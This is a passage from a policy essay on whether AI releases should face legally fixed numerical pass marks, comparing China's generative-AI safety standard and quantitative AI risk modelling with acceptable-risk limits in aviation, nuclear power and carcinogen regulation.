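The body of the standard requires a 90% pass rate, while the sampling methods and refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The T in GB/T also means the whole standard is formally a recommendation. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, however, such standards become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them in enforcement, and companies face these criteria when they file a service with China's internet regulator. CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the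 stricter measures are when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

The idea is older than the standard. In February 2024, the committee behind the standard, National Technical Committee 260, published a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It already named more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, and gave guidelines on answering questions about China's political system.

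Several features of the standard would improve other gates. It sets the pass mark before the test, and outsiders can see it. It also limits both how often a model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model can't just avoid politics.

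But a score of 90% is weak evidence about any one risk, because the standard pools the results for all 31. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 questions on each kind. A model could fail every question about gender, age and health discrimination and still score about 92.5% if it answered everything else acceptably, including questions on unrelated risks such as trade secrets.

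A separate mark for each risk would avoid pooling the results, but it would require larger samples. If a model answered all 25 questions on age discrimination acceptably, testers could be 95% confident only that it fails fewer than about 11% of such questions. To get that figure below 1%, they would need about 300 questions on each risk, or 9,300 for the whole list.

The overall mark also has no margin for chance. To be 95% confident that the true pass rate is above 90%, a company using 1,000 questions from a very large bank could allow at most 84 failures, rather than 100.

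Even with a precise score, it would be hard to estimate harm. Each failure counts the same, whether the model incites terrorism or reveals a business secret. The developer can also build the question bank, and easy questions produce a high score. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible, but it inflates the score if the final test reuses those questions. Because the testers judge one answer at a time, they would also miss a model that ranks one group of tenants slightly lower in replies that each look reasonable.

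The political content raises a different problem, because a checker can mark an accurate answer as harmful to the "national image". A model may therefore score better by leaving out true information. The pass rate then measures both safety and compliance with the government's views, and no one can tell from a single number how much it reflects each. Any government that writes numerical criteria for speech has to decide which speech counts as a failure, and a precise-looking pass mark can hide that decision.

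### Should the law fix the pass mark?

A pass mark set by law would apply to every developer, which would ease the competitive pressure Anthropic cited when it loosened its commitments. A company also can't rewrite a law shortly before a launch.

A public pass mark would also limit the government. The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. Outsiders can't prove that officials departed from a secret standard. If the law had contained a criterion in June, Anthropic could have tested its models against it before launch, and a court could have asked whether the government had followed that criterion.

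The main argument against fixed numbers is that they go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years, and they want the Commission to update it. A pass mark tied to a particular test would probably go out of date sooner. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a law that used that benchmark could no longer distinguish Astra from a more capable model.

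Legislation is slow by comparison. China took 14 months to get from its technical document to the final standard, which took effect six months later. The chairs of the EU drafting group suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. OpenAI and Anthropic can release several models in that time.

This objection is more serious for a test's questions, which go stale quickly, than for its pass mark. A decision to tolerate one discriminatory answer in a thousand could last for years. China's standard keeps the 90% mark fixed and has testers renew the questions every month, but a new set may be easier than the old one. An independent body could write the questions and run an older model on each new set. If that model scored 92% last month and 97% on the new questions, the test has probably become easier, and the body should correct for this before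 anyone uses the result to approve a release.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to limit by statute, because the acceptable level depends on how well society can defend itself. In June an American official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If that was right, the same model with the same score was too dangerous in June but might have been acceptable in July, and no fixed number in a statute could have reflected that change.

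For such risks, the law could instead specify who decides, how quickly, and on what published grounds. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Regulators would still need staff who can build new tests as models outgrow the old ones. The EU drafting group's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

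## Acceptable-risk numbers in nuclear, aviation and public health regulation

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and cancer-causing chemicals have used published numerical limits for decades. These limits apply to the harm itself, such as a person's yearly chance of death, or to the failures that cause it. This helps a limit stay in use as the technology changes. For example, the limit for catastrophic failures in today's airliners dates from the Concorde programme of the 1960s.

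A risk acceptance criterion is a rule that sets how much risk is tolerable. It doesn't have to be a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a regulator can instead require the best available technology or the consent of the people at risk. Regulators usually combine a number with some other rule.

### Aviation: one in a billion flight-hours

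The US Federal Aviation Administration sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers of large aircraft these approximate figures:

| Severity of failure | Effect | Highest frequency per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
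| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that roughly 10% resulted from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours. Checking this by adding up the probabilities of every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one per billion flight-hours.

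The figure therefore combines the accident rate of the time with a rough percentage and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but warns that it is not a target for accident rates.

A manufacturer can't show compliance by flying the aircraft, since that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Instead, its engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They then divide the permitted risk among the components. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two independent units fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. They will fail together once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit.

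The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If one failure in every thousand comes from a shared cause, such as a fire that destroys both units, the aircraft will lose both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes. To protect passengers when the calculation is wrong, it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it won't accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen.

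### Nuclear power: two limits and a duty to do better

In 1986 the report of a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The document treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

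HSE based these figures on risks people already ran. The limit for workers is about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because workers know the risks and have some choice, while neighbours of a plant don't. The public limit also matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. A risk of 1 in a million was about the chance of being electrocuted at home, which hardly affects how people behave.

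These comparisons show what people put up with, which is weaker than showing what they would agree to. HSE partly recognises this by distinguishing "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. People tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, and expect whoever creates it to keep reducing it.

Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It has to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000 each, or one death every 20 years on average. A filter that halves the risk and lasts 40 years would prevent one death. The regulator, HSE, valued preventing a death at about £1 million in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), or more for risks that people especially dread. The operator would have to buy the filter at £900,000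 and probably at £1.5 million, but could refuse at £100 million. The operator has to spend more for the same reduction in risk when the risk is closer to the upper limit.

An operator can therefore keep a plant's risk well below 1 in 10,000 and still break the law by leaving out a cheap precaution. Most industries are far below the upper limits. Around 2000, a British construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, or 21 times lower than the limit for workers.

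The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British reactors, keeps both public limits in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The numbers have no legal force of their own, and inspectors use them to decide where to look hardest. A plant above the upper limit can keep operating only if its operator shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should also seek a plan to reduce it as soon as practicable.

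Operators show compliance mainly by modelling, as in aviation. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100,000 attempts. Both would fail together about once in 10 million years, which is rare enough unless something could disable both. Engineers trace thousands of such sequences and add up the results. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the totals for the UK EPR, a reactor design, with the regulator's numerical targets.

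Human error is harder to model than equipment failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. In 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the yearly chance that plant failure would cause an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million. It then used expert judgement to allow for factors it could not quantify, which raised the estimate up to tenfold, to 1 in 100,000.

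### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between a plant that might kill one neighbour and a plant that might kill a whole town. To distinguish between them, regulators use a frequency-consequence (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents would kill at least N people.

Suppose a chemical works could have an accident that kills 60 people once in 8,000 years, and another that kills 200 once in 20,000 years. The combined frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more is 1/8,000 + 1/20,000 = 0.000175 a year, or about once in 5,700 years. HSE treats the risk as intolerable if accidents of that size are more frequent than once in 5,000 years, so the works narrowly passes. Only the larger accident kills 100 or more, so at 100 deaths the curve drops to once in 20,000 years.

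The limit comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous industrial plants. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgement. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

For a works with 1,000 neighbours, the upper limits allow ten times as many deaths if people die one at a time as they do if 50 die in a single accident. An accident that kills 50 people once every 5,000 years causes an average of one death a century. If each neighbour faced the individual limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, there would be an average of one death every ten years.

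HSE explains that a large accident also disrupts a whole area, destroys property, spreads fear and raises questions about who was responsible. The extra strictness makes sense if it accounts for that damage, but it could divert money from measures that would save more people if it only reflects the attention that disasters get. ONR is stricter still about radiation accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, and sets an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for a site and a lower level of 1 in 10 million.

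### Carcinogens: from high doses to low ones

To estimate how many deaths a release of radiation would cause, regulators need to know how dangerous a small dose is. HSE estimates that each millisievert, a unit of radiation dose, adds a 5 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer. The best evidence comes from people who received large doses, such as atomic bomb survivors and hospital patients. Regulators assume that no dose is completely safe and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose.

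Little direct evidence exists on the effects of small doses, and it would be very hard to get. If 100,000 people each received an extra millisievert, the estimate implies five more cancer deaths, which no survey could detect among the about 25,000 that the group would have anyway.

American regulators face the same difficulty with chemicals. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that because no level was known to be safe, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. It had not estimated how many deaths the cut would prevent.

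The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion won a majority, but Justice Stevens's leading opinion held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must first show a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. He left the agency to draw the line between them, and allowed it to make cautious assumptions when the science was uncertain.

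OSHA then did the calculation and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It estimated that exposure at the old limit over a working lifetime would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to 10. The remaining risk was still ten times as high as the Court's example of a significant one. The Court's test determines when OSHA may act, but the limit also depends on what industry can achieve.

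When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up contaminated sites, it generally aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The 1 in a million figure became established in the 1970s, when the Food and Drug Administration used it for traces of animal drugs in food after first proposing 1 in 100 million. The EPA adopted the 1 in 10,000 figure in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, as a presumed upper limit for the most exposed person, after comparing it with other everyday risks.

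To check a site against the range, the agency measures the contamination, estimates how much a person would take in over many years, and multiplies that intake by the estimated risk per unit of dose. Nobody confirms the result by counting cancers near the site. For benzene, the risk per unit of dose is estimated from rubber workers who breathed far more of it than the public does. That estimate implies that breathing air with 0.13 to 0.45 micrograms of benzene per cubic metre for a lifetime adds a cancer risk of 1 in a million.

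### What the numbers rely on

All these standards depend on a harm that someone can count, usually deaths or cancers. HSE considered adding the financial costs of an accident and the "shock and disruption to social and political life", but there was no agreed way to value them. It used deaths alone and asked decision-makers to bear the rest in mind. Public concern can also lead to regulation when deaths are few. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although HSE notes that such deaths had been rare.

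The standards also need a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour, a year or a lifetime. British nuclear safety and the EPA's range both have an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, but the British limit is per year and the EPA's is per lifetime. Over 70 years, the British limit adds up to a risk of about 1 in 143. Similarly, someone who drank eight of Stevens's glasses of water a day for 70 years would have about a 1 in 4,900 chance of dying from them, which is no longer obviously insignificant.

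To set a probability limit, regulators must know how the harm comes about, either through a sequence of failures or through a dose. When they don't, they often use other kinds of requirements. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations happen in too many different circumstances. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For many workplace chemicals, HSE could not link exposure to a probability of illness, so it based limits on the highest dose with no observed harm, reduced by a safety factor, or on what good practice could achieve.

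A calculation also needs a record of past failures. Reactor disasters are rare, but pumps and valves have failed often enough that engineers know their failure rates. Failure rates for complex software are harder to establish. In 1992, HSE accepted a claim of no better than one failure per 10,000 demands for safety software in reactors, and British designs had to back up computer-based protection with a simpler, hard-wired system. When a new system has no adequate record, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design, which the manufacturer can relax once it has service data.

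Someone must have the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The benzene case was partly about how much of that power Congress had given OSHA. In Britain, HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, but regulators set the numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that how people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and affects costs and delays. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In a March 2026 statement to Parliament, ministers promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework.

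## Whether acceptable-risk numbers carry over to AI

A regulator who wanted to treat AI like aviation would name a maximum frequency for some harm, such as one death per so many conversations. A developer could then release a model only after showing that it stayed below that figure. The argument for doing this has six premises:

1. People can count the harm.
2. They can estimate how likely it is.
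3. Exposure comes in sensible units, such as flight-hours.
4. The system stays the same after the regulator approves it.
5. Someone can add different harms together.
6. Someone has the authority to set the figure.

For plane crashes, all six hold fairly well. For AI, the answer depends on the harm.

### Counting the harm

Some harms from AI are as easy to count as plane crashes. If an assistant gives a nurse the wrong dose, the hospital can record the injury, and a company robbed by hackers can add up its losses. Deciding which of these harms to attribute to a model is harder. Koessler and colleagues start from the test courts use, which is whether the harm would have happened without the model. They think this test alone would include too much, because a general-purpose model contributes slightly to a vast number of events. A limit could therefore cover only direct effects, including harm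 to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

This rule makes counting feasible partly by leaving out harms that may be large. Other harms have few effects that can be counted. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of someone whose personal data is exposed or monitored without consent. She may suffer no injury or financial loss. The harm may be that she fears what others will do with the data, or avoids things she would otherwise have done.

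### Conversations, users and years

For a chatbot, the obvious equivalent of a flight-hour is a conversation. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and fails seriously in one of every 100,000, it fails seriously 10,000 times a day. Even aviation's limit of one in a billion would allow about one serious failure a day.

At the same rate, someone who has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, has about a 3.6% chance of experiencing at least one failure in a year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can seem improbable in a single interaction but very probable over a year of interactions. A company that can choose which unit to report can therefore make the same risk look low or high.

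A limit on the yearly total would prevent a popular model from causing enormous harm at a low failure rate, but it would treat users of different models unequally. If each company could cause at most 1,000 failures a year, the chatbot with a billion daily conversations could fail only once in 365 million conversations. A start-up's chatbot with 100,000 daily conversations could fail once in 36,500, so each conversation with it could be 10,000 times as risky. British regulators faced a similar problem with dangerous factories, and limit both the risk to each neighbour and the frequency of large accidents. An AI regulator could likewise limit both the risk to each user and the yearly total.

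Conversations also vary more than flight-hours do. One may be a single question about spelling, while another may set an agent to work for a day on a company's servers. A task or an hour of work would be a better unit for agents. No such unit works well for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for failures and may need only one. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm worldwide over 12 months. But they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year window could miss an attack by someone who got help from the model in its first month.

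### Estimating the probability

Developers can measure common failures directly. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, which is accurate enough to set a limit with a margin. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so analysts have to model how one would happen, as nuclear engineers do.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the engineers' approach to AI. It aims to turn a benchmark score into a statement about harm that a regulator could compare with a limit, for example that analysts can be 90% confident that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it multiplies the number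 of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

One of the nine concerns skilled gangs of about ten people who attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated how common this would be without AI:

| Quantity | Best estimate | Low | High |
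|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 | 500 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 25% | 90% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of then gaining higher access rights | 70% | 25% | 90% |

The researchers reached the figure of ten gangs by assuming that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. They chose 200 as the number of attempts, having estimated 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the assumption that a gang needs about one ransom a month to keep going.

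An attack must pass several more steps after the three in the table, and the researchers put the overall chance of technical success at roughly 10%. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year would then succeed about 200 times a year. But the low figures for gangs and attempts per gang give a total of 75 attempts a year, and the high figures give 20,000. Both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true uncertainty is smaller than this range suggests, but it is large even before accounting for AI.

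To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers took hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks and asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. A computer then drew many random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

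Each expert had to make 50 estimates for one kind of attack, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. They checked this method on the ransomware case. The AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI's.

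Expected damage rose in seven of the nine cases when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimator's rationale was that such tools might hinder attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average. This suggests that part of the fall came from the method.

The calculations also omit several things that matter for a release decision. They assume that attackers get past the AI's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They exclude entirely new kinds of attack, and the nine cases they cover don't add up to the total risk from hacking. Once an AI solves every benchmark task, its estimate stays the same however much more capable it becomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Ziosi and colleagues, reviewing the field in April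 2026, still call risk modelling for frontier AI nascent.

The work is still useful because critics can see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks 80% of the gangs both steal and encrypt data, instead of 40%, can double the number of gangs and see how the result changes. People can also check some predictions later. If a calculation implies that damage will rise tenfold and damage stays flat, something in the calculation was wrong.

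There is much less evidence for checking estimates of the risk from biological weapons. The lack of recent attacks sets only a loose upper bound on the risk so far. Thirty years without an attack would show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance had been below about 10%, but would be weak evidence about the risk in a world with more capable AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant history for loss of human control over AI.

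### Changes after approval

An airliner has a fixed design, and its manufacturer needs approval for major changes. A developer can also freeze a model, but what people can do with it will still change. A model that fails a hacking task in the laboratory may succeed six months later with better software around it.

Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly steals it without encrypting it. A calculation based on the old method would need revision even if AI had not changed.

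The law can deal with some of this. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial change (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). A regulator could go further by approving one version of a model with a stated set of tools, for a limited time. That would work for a model the developer runs on its own computers, but if the developer has published the weights, people can keep using their copies after the approval expires.

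Regulators would also need to know how much harm occurs after release so they can compare it with the forecast. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how people use their models, and that reporting is largely voluntary.

### Adding different harms together

A regulator can avoid adding harms together by setting a separate limit for each, but separate limits don't control the total risk. If a model faces ten limits and each allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a different disaster, it can meet them all and still have about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing at least one.

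American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three. Combining the limits was simple because all three dangers do broadly the same kind of harm to people.

AI can cause harms such as theft, death, discrimination and loss of trust, which have no common unit. Risk managers sometimes accept a greater risk if they have reduced another risk by at least as much. By that reasoning, a model that treated one ethnic group worse could be acceptable if it prevented enough cyberattacks. That group would have good reason to object, since others would get the benefit.

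### Who sets the figure

Developers already decide how much risk other people will bear, usually without stating a figure. Stelling and colleagues recommend that one company replace its vague wording with the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity, with severity measured in terms such as lives lost or economic damage.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits. Levy and Perl's certificate also depends on a public authority. But regulators disagree widely even about familiar dangers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter, making a yearly chance of 1 in a billion unacceptable.

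Many regulators copy their acceptable-risk figures from other industries. This is harder to justify for AI, whose benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation and applied it to ships, using company revenue to measure benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

AI's risks also cross borders more easily than a reactor's usually do. If an American regulator accepts some chance of a pandemic, people in Kenya bear part of that risk without having a vote. A national regulator therefore has less authority to set a limit for global catastrophes than for a faulty medical assistant sold in one country. A national limit is still worth having, since the alternative is usually that a company decides for everyone.

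### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that risk limits should inform release decisions but not determine them. They suggest using the limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first states how much risk is too much. Analysts then estimate how risk rises with a model's abilities, and the company sets its capability threshold at the point where the risk would otherwise exceed the limit. At launch, the company relies mainly on the capability threshold, because it can measure abilities more reliably than risk.

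Suppose a regulator will let a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Suppose analysts also estimate that a model that solves 40% of a set of laboratory problems would add 1 in 50,000, and a model that solves 60% would add 1 in 5,000. The developer might then require stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. Unlike OpenAI's biology marks, the 50% mark would be tied to the risk of an attack.

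A risk limit can also use the same unit for hacking and for biological weapons, so a company can see whether it is stricter about one danger than the other. It leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Like any pass mark set in advance, it makes a bad result harder to excuse.

Risk estimation can still produce a conveniently low number. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can aim for a particular total. Estimation is also difficult because companies know most about their models, while governments know most about potential attackers and society's weak points.

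Risk estimates may be too poor to decide a release directly, but the proposal still uses them to set the threshold that decides it. In the example, if the analysts' estimates were ten times too low, a model that solved 40% of the problems would already add twice the tolerable risk, and the developer would release it without stronger safeguards. The proposal does not remove such errors, but it has analysts make the estimates before anyone knows the new model's score, while outsiders can still challenge the reasoning.

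Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. That is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives a company an easy way to ignore an estimate it dislikes. They also suggest that a company could be required to notify a regulator if the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and that the regulator might have the power to veto the release. This would help prevent companies from ignoring estimates.

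### Can a right have a pass mark?

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as an engineer would. But the harms it covers include violations of fundamental rights, such as the rights to dignity, privacy, equality and a fair trial. Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

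This is close to a release gate, but the Act gives no figures. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to choose its own measure of discrimination and pass mark. The European Commission said in the assessment accompanying its proposal for the Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone should try to set acceptable-risk numbers for AI. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, in a 2022 article on data protection that Gasiola and colleagues cite, treat rights as moral boundaries on what companies and governments may do. On that view, a company can't justify crossing a boundary by showing that the benefits are large or that it crosses only occasionally. Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), objects to risk regulation more generally. She argues that it handles hard-to-quantify harms badly,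 tends to try to fix a technology when it might be better not to use it, and can make political decisions look technical. Fry adds that any definition of risk reflects a view about whose interests matter, and that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probabilities.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already judge how serious a violation is. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. More often, judges decide that one right outweighs another in a particular situation. Judges who do this are ranking harms without putting a price on them, and Gasiola and colleagues think regulators can do the same.

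They then propose considering severity first. Multiplying probability by severity can make a grave but unlikely harm look trivial. Suppose, on an invented scale, that one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a harm of severity 1. Their expected harms are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second system looks worse. A regulator who starts with severity would still examine the first system, and would estimate probabilities only for systems whose possible harms are grave enough.

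Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act already works roughly like this. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, however rarely a particular system might cause harm. Probability can matter at a later stage, because a company whose product falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the stricter rules if it finds that the product poses no significant risk in practice.

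Because the company makes that assessment itself, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", choosing whichever calculation method gives the lowest risk. For example, a company could assign zero probability to a harm it has never observed, which would give it a reason to collect as little data as possible. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. A regulator could also require the company to use an upper bound for the violation rate. If the company had checked only 100 decisions and found no violation, it would have to assume a rate of up to about 3%, so it would benefit from collecting more data.

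Severity-first assessment is a good way to decide which systems need strict rules or a ban. It doesn't supply a pass mark, because ranking violations by severity doesn't determine how many of each to allow. It could also miss small harms to very many people. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but add up to a large risk. A regulator who excluded systems with mild effects from further assessment would never calculate that total, unless severity included the number of people affected.

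The objection that rights have no price is stronger against trading one person's rights for another person's benefit than against measuring how often rights are violated. No court may knowingly convict an innocent person, but every court system convicts some by mistake, and counting those mistakes helps people reduce them. Similarly, a company can count how often its software wrongly rejects applicants from each ethnic group without implying that some number of these rejections is fair. If the error rate reaches the pass mark, the company must stop and repair the system, and it should keep looking for violations even when the rate is below the mark.

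### Where the numbers work

Numerical limits are most useful when a product has a narrow job and its failures are recorded. With broader systems and less tangible harms, one or both of these conditions fail, so different rules make sense for different cases.

| Harm | Do the numbers carry over? | Main reason | Sensible use of a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a product with a narrow job, such as a dose calculator | Yes | People can count injuries and uses, and the product can stay fixed | A limit that blocks release |
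| Frequent, checkable chatbot failures, such as data leaks | Mostly | Developers can measure the rate but may not know how much harm each failure does | Limits per user and on the total |
| Cyberattacks with AI help | Partly | Losses have a common unit, but estimates of AI's effect can differ more than tenfold | Helping to set capability thresholds |
| Biological attacks with AI help | Partly | Deaths are countable, but there are very few past attacks to learn from | Helping to set capability thresholds, with a wide margin |
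| Loss of control over AI | Not yet | There is no history from which to estimate a probability | A stated limit that shows what a safety argument would have to prove |
| Discrimination in a specific decision | Partly | Error rates are countable, but the wrong has no agreed price | A limit on measured gaps, alongside a duty to fix violations |
| Loss of dignity, privacy or a fair trial | Mostly no | Severity can be ranked, but no tolerable frequency follows | Counting violations, with bans on the worst uses |
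| Damage to elections or public trust | No | The harm has no agreed unit and many possible causes | Tracking changes over time |

The two rows on AI-assisted attacks could change soonest. If companies and governments recorded how attackers use AI, and compared each year's losses with earlier forecasts, they could learn how large a margin the estimates need. Better records would help less with elections, because even a perfect count of misleading answers would not show how much they had damaged a vote, or how much damage a country should accept.

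## Harms that fall on groups

Even an accurate overall failure rate doesn't show which users the failures affect. Suppose that 5% of a voice assistant's users have a strong regional accent. The assistant answers 80% of their questions correctly and 99% of everyone else's. If everyone asks equally often, its overall score is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 99%, or just over 98%, so it passes a gate that requires 98%. Yet it fails people with the accent twenty times as often as it fails others. If they made up only 1% of users, the assistant could get every one of their questions wrong and still pass.

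### A separate gate for each group

One remedy is to apply the pass mark to each group separately, but that takes much more testing. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 with the accent. If the assistant answered one question from each of them correctly, testers could be 95% confident only that it fails this group less than about 6% of the time. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below the 2% the gate allows, they would need about 150 such people and no failures. They would need even more people to compare groups, roughly 1,100 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant scores 98% for one and 96% for another.

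A company can meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the assistant worse for the groups it serves best. It can't meet a minimum score for each group that way, so a gate that limits the gap should also set a minimum.

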